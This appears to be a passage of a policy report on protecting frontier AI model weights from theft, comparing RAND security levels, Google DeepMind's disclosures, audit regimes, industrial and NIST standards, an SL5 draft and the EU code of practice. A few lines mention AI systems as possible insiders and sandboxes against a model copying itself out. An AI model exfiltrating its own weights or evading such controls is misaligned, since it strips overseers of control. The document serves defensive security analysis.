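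If every company follows one list, an attacker who finds a method that the list misses can use it everywhere. Different controls make it less likely that every company's model is stolen, but they don't make it less likely that at least one is. When the models are equally dangerous, one theft is enough to release the capability. Suppose two firms each have a 17% risk of theft. If an attack that beats one always beats the other, the chance of losing at least one model is 17%. If their failures are independent, it is about 30%.

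The defender is still right that a list can't prove two companies equally secure, but it can show some differences between them. If Firm B has no rule against an engineer copying the weights without a colleague's approval, anyone who compared its list with Firm A's would see the gap. If Firm B has such a rule but colleagues approve every request without reading it, the lists would match, and someone would have to test the rule to discover that it doesn't work.

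## Can an outsider check a claimed security level?

Outsiders can currently check very little. Developers publish detailed evidence about what their models can do but much less about how well they protect the weights, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company's own description. When US authorities audited organisations in other industries that had assessed their own security, they found that many lacked basic protections.

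### What Google published about its models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 25 pages long and deals mostly with the model's abilities. Only four sentences describe the security of the model's weights. The table lists some of Google's conclusions with the evidence for them.

| Google's conclusion | Evidence published |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro is below the cyber threshold | It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of 13 realistic attacks from start to finish |
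| It is below the manipulation threshold | A study with 610 participants, plus about 75,000 prompts from outside testers |
| It is below the AI research thresholds | Scores on a set of research tasks, compared with solutions written by people |
| Google has "robust" measures to protect the weights | A list of seven kinds of measure |

The seven measures are identity and access management, physical security, red teaming, endpoint security, infrastructure hardening, a vulnerability reward programme, and threat detection and response. They are close to the level 2 examples in version 3.0 of Google's framework, which was then in force, with infrastructure hardening added from level 3. Google does not name a level, and almost any large technology company could truthfully list the same ones, so a reader can only guess that Gemini 3 Pro had roughly level 2 security.

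Two of the seven, red teaming and a vulnerability reward programme, are ways of testing the others. In red teaming, people imitate attackers, while the reward programme pays outsiders who report flaws. Google gives no security results from either, so a reader can't tell who played the attackers, how long they had or whether anyone came close to accessing the weights.

Google DeepMind's shorter model cards contain even less. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (all 2026) name no security level for the weights, describe no controls that protect them and cite no test of those controls. These omissions are weak evidence about how well the weights are protected, because Google DeepMind puts its full results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports, and the card for 3.7 Flash links to one.

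Google doesn't reassess every model from scratch. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, it relied largely on its assessment of an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it judged that the newer models had no meaningful new abilities in the areas its framework covers. Fortune reported a similar policy for the Gemini 2.5 models, for which a Google spokesperson promised a fuller safety report "once per model family".

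That may be enough for abilities, if the models in a family are alike. It works less well for security, which can change while the model stays the same. A company might move the weights to a new data centre or give another team access to them. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro is also about five months older than Security Level 2+, so it cannot show how Google applies that level.

### When a model comes close to a threshold

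Google judged that none of these models had reached a CCL, so it had no occasion to claim the security level attached to one. It came closer with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because at first it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold, for which it recommended level 2 security. Google DeepMind says that in such cases it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the threshold. The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes this history, but not what security Deep Think's weights had before Google reached that conclusion.

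When Anthropic had a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4, it at least announced which standard it was applying. This was Anthropic's own claim, but it was specific enough for critics to dispute.

Anyone checking a company's security also needs to check its assessment of the model's abilities, because the recommended security level can depend on it. Some of the experts who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both CBRN scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the alert threshold, which warns that a CCL may be near, but not the CCL itself. It cited modest average scores and the experts' need to steer the model to get some of the details. That decision may well be right, but if Google had decided that the model had reached the CCL, its framework would have recommended Security Level 2+.

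Google says it continues "to deploy mitigations" for CBRN and cyber risks. "Mitigations" can mean filters on the model's answers as well as protection for its weights. Mitch and colleagues report that Google adopted "more robust security measures" after an earlier Gemini model approached the cyber threshold, but don't say what those measures were.

Other developers' documents also concentrate on the model. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists malicious use, loss of control and three kinds of dangerous ability as the subjects of its assessment. The list covers what the model might do or help someone do, but not theft of its weights. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents and the related safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It describes such documents as public accounts that companies give even when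 "the most decision-critical evidence" stays inside the organisation.

### Estimates from people close to the companies

Outsiders who rate companies from published documents, as SaferAI's researchers did in 2025, also can't tell how secure the companies actually are.

Someone who works with the companies may know more. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. In the same estimate, a few very advanced laboratories might have been starting on SL4, and some were at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years.

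This is an informed guess, as Thiergart acknowledged by noting that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart gave no method in the talk and did not rank the companies by name. The talk is also more than a year old.

Words like "finishing" and "starting" suggest progress through RAND's lists of controls, not success against the attackers. A company could have started on several SL4 controls without reaching SL3 if an engineer acting alone could still copy the weights.

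Another remark in the talk makes the estimate harder to interpret. Thiergart said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights. RAND's SL2 list allows weights only on servers, so a company with such copies had not implemented the whole list. The estimate and this remark may have been about different companies.

Outsiders can also learn from known incidents. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. That is direct evidence that Google's controls failed to stop an insider from taking valuable secrets. It is weaker evidence about the security of the model weights, which are easier to guard. The absence of a known theft is even weaker evidence, since a capable thief would try to copy the weights unnoticed.

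Thiergart suggested that the government could reward companies for reaching a security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. This would encourage companies to improve their security but also to overstate it, so someone would have to check their claims before granting the reward.

### What a simulated attack can show

The most direct check is to hire people to try to steal the weights, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence for the claimed security level than it may seem.

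In the previous section, a criminal syndicate had a 42% chance of stealing Firm B's weights, mostly by bribing an engineer. Even testers who could imitate the syndicate perfectly, bribery included, would fail 58% of the time. If the attempts were independent, five in a row would fail about 7% of the time and six in a row about 4% (0.58⁶ ≈ 0.04). An outsider would therefore need to see about six failures in a row to be fairly confident that a company was better protected than Firm B.

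Stronger claims need more tests. To show with similar confidence that a syndicate's chance of success is below 20%, testers would have to fail about 14 times in a row (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). One operation at RAND's OC3 tier can cost up to $1 million, so 14 full-scale tests could cost $14 million. At OC4, an operation can cost ten times as much and 14 tests could cost $140 million, so nobody could realistically test SL4 or SL5 this way.

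Testers can save time by starting with some access. For example, the company gives the outside team on RAND's SL3 list an employee's credentials, so the team doesn't have to spend months obtaining them. The value of the result depends heavily on which routes the team may try. If the team could try only Firm B's eight technical routes, Firm B would pass about 96% of tests (0.995⁸ ≈ 0.96), even though an attacker could easily rob it by bribing an employee.

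Testers can't blackmail an engineer, but they can ask one to play a dishonest employee, or check the access rules to see whether a single person could copy the weights. A list of controls helps here because auditors can use it to examine routes that a simulated attack leaves out. For outsiders to learn something from a company's tests, the company would have to disclose the result, which attacker the testers imitated, what access they started with and which methods were off limits.

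### What happened when organisations assessed themselves

Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, electricity, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They concluded that organisations are less likely to comply fully when no independent party checks them.

Health care is one of their main examples. Under HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, the government at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments and seldom carried out a formal audit unless it had received a complaint or a breach report. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

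The Department of Defense let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, audits of a sample of contractors found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Under CMMC 2.0, the certification scheme that RAND cites in its SL3 list, many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

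The failure rate among frontier AI companies could be much lower, because companies such as Google and Anthropic employ security specialists, whereas HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, including small medical practices with no security staff. But the defence contractors fell short of a written list of required controls, and a company that judges itself against a goal such as "likely thwart" has much more room to be generous.

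Independent checks can also fail. Companies use outside scanning tools to look for weaknesses in their networks and show that they meet the payment card industry's rules. Researchers found that some of these tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Government inspectors concluded in 2024 that HIPAA audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records. The number of HIPAA investigators also fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

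A shortage of auditors should be less of a problem in AI, because there are few frontier developers to audit. A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem, since an auditor would have to understand both ordinary network security and how researchers work with the weights.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because organisations publish too little data about how their defences perform. Their evidence shows that self-assessment often misses or hides failures, but it does not show how many thefts or breaches independent audits prevent.

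### A fixed list or the company's own plan?

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. In some of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, that standard is a fixed list of requirements. Contractors who handle classified information, for example, have to follow detailed procedures, and one security manager told the researchers that clear requirements made compliance easier. Other interviewees found such lists too rigid.

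The federal programme for high-risk chemical facilities set 18 performance standards, on matters such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each facility choose how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence around the site would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling entry to the building would work better.

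Google's approach to RAND's levels resembles this one, because Google adopts the outcome and chooses its own controls. But the chemical facilities also had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan for meeting each standard, which officials then reviewed. Mitch and colleagues consider such a review critical wherever companies choose their own measures, because that freedom can lead them to underinvest. Google does not publish such a plan, and its framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve one before it uses a RAND level.

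The payment card industry combines the two methods. It has detailed requirements, but a company that struggles to meet one can use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same objective. RAND similarly holds that an organisation may depart from a benchmark if it reaches the same goals in another way, but the card industry requires the company to prove this to someone else.

Outcome-based rules require the auditor to decide how much security is enough, and two competent auditors may disagree. Fixed rules and official guidance become outdated. By 2020, the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade, and some facilities no longer found it relevant. The government can no longer enforce its security programme for these facilities because the programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

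An external review under a developer's own policy usually checks whether the developer is following that policy. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, called for independent testing of whether its security programme met the company's ASL-3 criteria. Such a review can reveal that a company has broken its commitments, but the company can also change them, as Anthropic did with its insider amendment.

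Google's policy lists security measures only as examples, so an auditor who found that Google had no dedicated insider-risk team could not call that a violation. An auditor working from RAND's SL3 list would at least record the missing insider programme and ask what Google used instead.

An outside review can check a claimed security level only if it covers security. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties in its framework "where required or appropriate". For Gemini 3 Pro, the independent groups Google describes tested the model's abilities and behaviour, and Google approved the launch through its own internal processes.

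The same question applies to new government checks, such as the European Commission's August 2026 requests for details of developers' security practices and the audits Illinois plans from 2028. If an auditor only compares a company's security with the company's own framework, two companies with very different security can both pass. A common list of security measures or a common set of attack tests would make the results easier to compare, but the requirements could become outdated.

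### Would publishing the controls help thieves?

A company has good reason to keep some details of its security secret. Decoy files stop working once a thief knows which ones they are. If a company published the rate of outgoing data that sets off an alarm, a thief would know how slowly to copy the weights. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief even more.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold general facts than specific details. A thief who learns that two people must approve access to the weights knows that bribing one may not be enough, which could as easily discourage the attempt as help it. Anthropic has published many of its controls and apparently didn't think this made its weights easy to steal. Secrecy also works least well against the strongest attackers. A state that can intercept communications or recruit an employee may learn how the defences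 work anyway, while the public does not.

The usual answer to the remaining problem is to show an inspector the details in confidence, and Mitch and colleagues describe regimes that do this. Contractors with access to classified information report a great deal about their security procedures to a Defense Department agency. Regulators can then publish findings without the plans behind them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts notices of violations and penalties on its website, and the health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people.

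Confidential inspection has drawbacks too. An agency that held every frontier developer's security plans would be a valuable target for spies. The public would also have to trust the inspector's competence, and the flawed payment card scans show that competence can't be assumed. But if an inspector can see the details, the need for secrecy no longer justifies withholding them from everyone outside the company.

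### Three designs for checking AI developers

Mitch and colleagues sketch three systems for AI security, each with an outside check.

| Proposal | Who checks | What they check against | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | A new federal institute, through audits, inspections and its own simulated attacks | A mixture of required measures and outcomes, including protection against states | A plan to correct the problem, penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure |
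| Approval of AI developers for federal use | An outside assessor | Required measures that become stricter with the sensitivity of the data | A plan to correct the problem, suspension or loss of approval |
| Certification by an industry consortium | An outside auditor, followed by a review committee | Measures agreed by the industry, with some freedom in how to apply them | A plan to correct the problem, suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure |

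The consortium would list certified companies in a public registry, so an outsider could check whether a developer had passed without needing to see its controls. But joining would be voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues think the consortium might set weaker standards to attract companies. The government system would cover every high-risk developer and could set the strictest requirements, but it would also cost companies the most. It would protect whistleblowers, who may know that controls are being bypassed when the security plan doesn't show it.

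All three systems would require more from developers than publishing a framework and judging their own compliance. None of them could certify a company yet, because Mitch and colleagues leave the detailed controls for later. Someone would have to write down what stopping a criminal syndicate or a state requires before an auditor could test a company's claim that it can do so.

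## How do other security rules connect a named attacker to required controls?

Factories, government agencies and makers of security products already use written lists of controls. Most of the rules behind those lists also specify what an organisation must do if it wants to leave a control out. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers uses a similar arrangement, and a task force of security specialists is drafting a detailed list of controls for RAND's highest level.

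### Three kinds of level in a factory

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computer systems that run factories, power stations and similar sites. RAND cites it as a framework that sets requirements rather than leaving each organisation to choose its own. The standards' four security levels, like RAND's five, are defined by the attacker. The table follows the wording in ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper from an industry alliance that promotes the standards.

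| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| SL4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

The levels share RAND's abbreviations but mean different things. SL1 here covers accidents and casual misuse, while RAND's SL1 should stop a hobbyist who is trying to break in. "Moderate resources" is much vaguer than RAND's OC3, which specifies ten professionals and $1 million.

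The standards attach requirements to each level. Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, a chip maker's guide for product designers, explains how this works for a single component. The requirements fall under seven headings, such as identification, data confidentiality and timely response to events, and some have stricter enhancements. The designer checks the component against these requirements to determine its level.

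A whole plant is harder to judge than a component, so the standards distinguish three kinds of level:

- **Target:** the level the plant's owner decides it needs, after assessing the risks.
- **Capability:** the level a component or system can provide by itself.
- **Achieved:** the level the finished installation actually reaches.

Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes a process in which the owner first sets the target, then buys and installs components with known capability levels.

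An AI developer's "SL3" could mean a target, a capability or an achieved level. The levels that Google recommends for each CCL are targets. A chip that supports confidential computing has a capability, but that capability protects nothing if researchers run the model with the feature switched off. The achieved level depends on every copy of the weights, including the one on a researcher's server.

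When Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated ASL-3, it claimed an achieved level under its own definitions. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro only lists kinds of measures, so it is closer to a statement of capability. Google can accept protection below its recommended level on other grounds, so a target of level 3 doesn't guarantee an achieved level of 3.

The distinction also helps with exceptions. If an old factory controller can't check passwords, its owner might lock it in a cabinet and put it behind a firewall. The standards call this a compensating countermeasure, and it counts towards the plant's achieved level but not the controller's capability level. Industrial Cyber's *ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance releases guide to ISA/IEC 62443 standards* explains that the capability level covers only what a product can do without such help.

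A plant that relies on compensating countermeasures must document them. ISA, the engineering society that co-publishes the series, calls for "comprehensive documentation" at the design stage, so that the achieved level reflects the countermeasures. Installers can also use and document them during certification tests or later audits. An auditor can therefore see which requirements the plant meets through compensating countermeasures rather than directly.

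### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, rates attackers more finely. Evaluators assign points to each attack for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. The total is the attack potential, which ranges from basic to high. To pass at a given potential, a product must resist every attack the evaluators can find that an attacker with that potential could carry out.

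The requirements often come from a protection profile, a published document that describes the threats to one type of product and what the product must do about them. If the profile requires strict conformance, a product must meet every requirement in it. A profile can instead allow demonstrable conformance, which lets a manufacturer meet different requirements if it shows that they are equivalent or more restrictive.

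RAND's lists don't make any particular measure compulsory, so a company may replace any of them with another that reaches the same goal. A profile written for model weights could require a second person's approval and allow equivalents for every other measure.

Common Criteria would be a poor fit for a whole AI company because a certificate applies to a particular version of a product, while a company's security changes whenever it hires an engineer or moves a model to a new cluster. The scheme would work better for a single piece of equipment, such as the tamper-resistant device RAND recommended for running models at SL5.

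### NIST's baselines

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for information systems. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects three baselines from it, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation therefore chooses its baseline by how much harm a failure could do, without first naming an attacker. Google's CCLs similarly start from the harm a stolen model could cause.

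The organisation considers the attacker when it tailors the baseline to its circumstances. It can remove a control that doesn't apply, use a compensating control or add others. It must record its reasons in the system's security plan, which a senior official reviews before allowing the system to operate.

Tailoring also includes specifying details that a control leaves open. NIST's dual authorisation control, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which ones. One AI company might require two approvals for any copying of the weights and another only for deleting backups, and both could say they had the control.

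### A detailed draft for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) fills in many of these blanks for RAND's highest level. This is version 0.1, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning it keeps NIST's text and adds values and guidance for AI developers. Readers can therefore see exactly what SL5 would add to controls that many high-security organisations already use.

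The draft starts from RAND's OC5 attacker and identifies what this attacker might want: the weights of models the company has designated as needing SL5, the research and software behind those models, and their inputs and outputs. It then presents an architecture to protect these assets and sets requirements for that architecture.

The design centres on "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connections. Any system that needs direct access to the weights has to be inside an enclave, where only code that the company has tested and signed can run. The table shows how the draft completes some of NIST's controls.

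| NIST control | What NIST leaves open | What the SL5 draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | The organisation's policy | All outside data waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening |
| Unescorted access to buildings | Which clearance people need | The highest of five staff sensitivity levels, with two authorised people present at all times |
| Entrances with interlocking doors | Where to put them | Every entry to and exit from the protected zones |
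| Device authentication | Which devices | The AI chips inside Weight Enclaves |
| Dual authorisation | Which actions | The company decides, with emphasis on protected models and their encryption keys; operations on the weights need someone at the highest sensitivity level |

This is far more specific than RAND's list, which makes some of the drawbacks easier to see. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and anything too large for its limited outgoing connection has to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they offer a speculative alternative of carrying updates between data centres once a day. A company that had promised only the goal of SL5 might not discover the problem with multi-site training until it tried to build the system.

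The draft also leaves out answering customers over the internet, the use that RAND found hardest to protect. The isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most to a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, when a model may be worth more for internal work than as a product.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom hardware. For most of the remaining controls, it relies on other demanding government baselines but does not yet map those baselines to SL5. It has no measures specifically for misaligned AI, though many of the defences against states would also help there.

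Three questions could change the design itself:

- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help
- whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt or manipulate a model
- whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state

The hardware isn't ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to protect data in memory, and the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Companies would have to influence chip designs years before they needed the chips.

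The draft is weaker on outside checks. Its building requirements come from US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager takes over accrediting the building. Two companies could therefore follow the same detailed specification but inspect themselves to different standards.

Still, the draft is some evidence that it is not too early to write a common list. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed, although, according to its acknowledgements, contributors may not endorse everything in it. If competitors' specialists can work on a shared draft for SL5, they should be able to do the same for SL2 and SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed much less.

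### How RAND SL3 entered and left the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them, and companies may also show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds, during which RAND's part in it shrank.

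| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | Much the same, with AI systems counted among possible insiders | The company chooses, but must include non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Link to RAND | "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | At least "the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | No level; RAND's report is an example of relevant guidance |
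| Defence against states | Encouraged, at SL4 or above, for companies that expect such attacks | Higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, where the detailed measures specify | Required if the company expects such attackers |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that it names a security level because people wanted the security measures to be more concrete. For safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, the drafters preferred to specify outcomes, because a fixed set of measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. They evidently thought that security against theft was settled enough to list specific measures.

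The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) replaced "benchmark" with "security goal", as Google had done a few weeks earlier. The change had practical effects because the second draft's own list of measures did not call for several people to approve sensitive access to the weights. RAND's SL3 list does, so that rule applied only through the draft's reference to the benchmark.

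The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't restore it. A company has to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, but it doesn't have to stop one of those people from acting alone.

### Objectives that stay and measures that can change

The final code takes a different route to flexibility. Companies define their own "Security Goal", which names the attackers they intend to stop. They also have to pursue 25 security objectives, each with at least one listed measure. Some examples:

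| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of the devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent unnecessary access to the weights | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months |
| Reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output |
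| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes around models |
| Check that defences against insiders work | Periodic tests of employees' integrity |

A company may replace a listed measure, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual, with an alternative that achieves the same objective. It must justify the substitute in a report to the EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026. The report must also describe how the measures meet the Security Goal and how far they align with relevant guidance, such as RAND's report.

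Google's unusual data centres would therefore justify replacing a measure, but not omitting it without explanation. Google could still choose its controls, as it wants to, but someone outside the company would see its reasons.

The code's list doesn't match any one RAND level. Integrity tests and confidential computing first appear in RAND's benchmarks at SL4, though the code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Sandboxes and checks for tampering with training data aren't on RAND's SL2 or SL3 lists, but both are among Google's examples for Security Level 2+. A developer following the code would need something much like 2+, including protection against insiders and non-state attackers. The code may therefore be part of the reason Google added that level.

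The code is vaguer about the attacker. Its third draft set SL3 as a minimum, but the final version requires a company to name "non-state external threats", which could mean a criminal syndicate or a lone professional. Companies must consider their models' abilities when choosing an attacker, but two with similar models could still pick attackers of very different strength.

The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google's clause on matching other companies, which could let Google rely on a competitor whose weights are merely easier to steal.

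### METR's example framework

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that developers can copy when they write a framework under the code. The first version followed the code's third draft, so it used RAND's levels. METR warns that the template isn't its view of an ideal framework.

| Model's ability | METR's first version | Google's version 3.1 |
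|---|---|---|
| Helps non-experts to build weapons that could cause mass casualties | SL3 | 2+ |
| Carries out sophisticated cyberattacks (METR), or helps people with high-impact ones (Google) | SL3 | 2+ |
| Roughly doubles the pace of AI progress (METR), or speeds it up substantially (Google) | SL4 or above | 3 |

The thresholds don't match exactly, but METR's example levels are higher in every row. METR's template also requires the security to be ready before the company develops the model. METR lists as a limitation that measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed".

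METR's template shows how easily security goals can be confused with lists of security measures. It refers to the "RAND SL3 security goal" for cyberattacks but to "RAND SL3 standards" for chemical and biological weapons. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard, so a company that copied both phrases would unintentionally make two slightly different promises.

The final code no longer mentioned SL3, but METR kept the SL3 goal for cyberattacks when it updated the template in August 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) aims to prevent theft "by most malicious attackers". METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe these levels and that the example measures may not be enough. A company that adopted this text would take its definition of the attacker from RAND and its default controls from the code.

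### What a default list costs

A default list of controls makes a company account for any it leaves out. Under the EU code, a company that doesn't background-check people who could get access to the weights has to show what it does instead, whereas under Google's framework an outsider has to argue that a missing control matters.

The best-known drawback is box-ticking. The second draft of the EU code suggested a performance indicator, the percentage of copies of the weights with the required measures in place, with a target of 100%. A company could reach 100% with an approval system in which colleagues accept every request without reading it. The third draft dropped all such indicators, and Oliver and colleagues told companies not to expect them in the final version. They also wanted measures to be hard to circumvent, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies for security.

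Exceptions can be too generous as well. Eight of the final code's 25 objectives are only to reduce a risk. Sending employees an annual reminder about phishing would reduce the risk of social engineering a little, so a company could claim it achieves the same objective as filtering suspicious emails. Common Criteria avoids this by requiring equivalence to the profile's requirements. The code's recitals mention "equal or superior" outcomes only when describing which innovations deserve wider adoption, and the substitution rule has no such test. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on the AI Office.

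Writing the justifications also takes time that security staff could spend on security. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some of the draft's provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and warned that they would use up limited resources for managing risk. The burden is real, particularly for small developers, though companies also have an interest in lighter rules. The final code lets small developers give less detail in their reports.

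Lists also change slowly compared with AI. The experts spent nine months on the EU code. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. Between reviews, they wanted guidance from the AI Office, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

A substitution rule solves half of this problem, because a company can replace an obsolete listed measure at once and explain why. But if attackers find a method that the list doesn't cover, no company has to justify lacking a control against it. For example, the code has no rule on employees acting alone, so a company might have every listed measure even though each of its engineers can copy the weights unaided.

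The Security Goal is supposed to cover such cases, because the listed measures are a minimum and the company still has to stop the attackers it has named. If those include a syndicate that bribes engineers, the company needs a control that isn't on the list. The AI Office would find it much harder to insist on that control if the goal were vague, such as protection against "insider threats".
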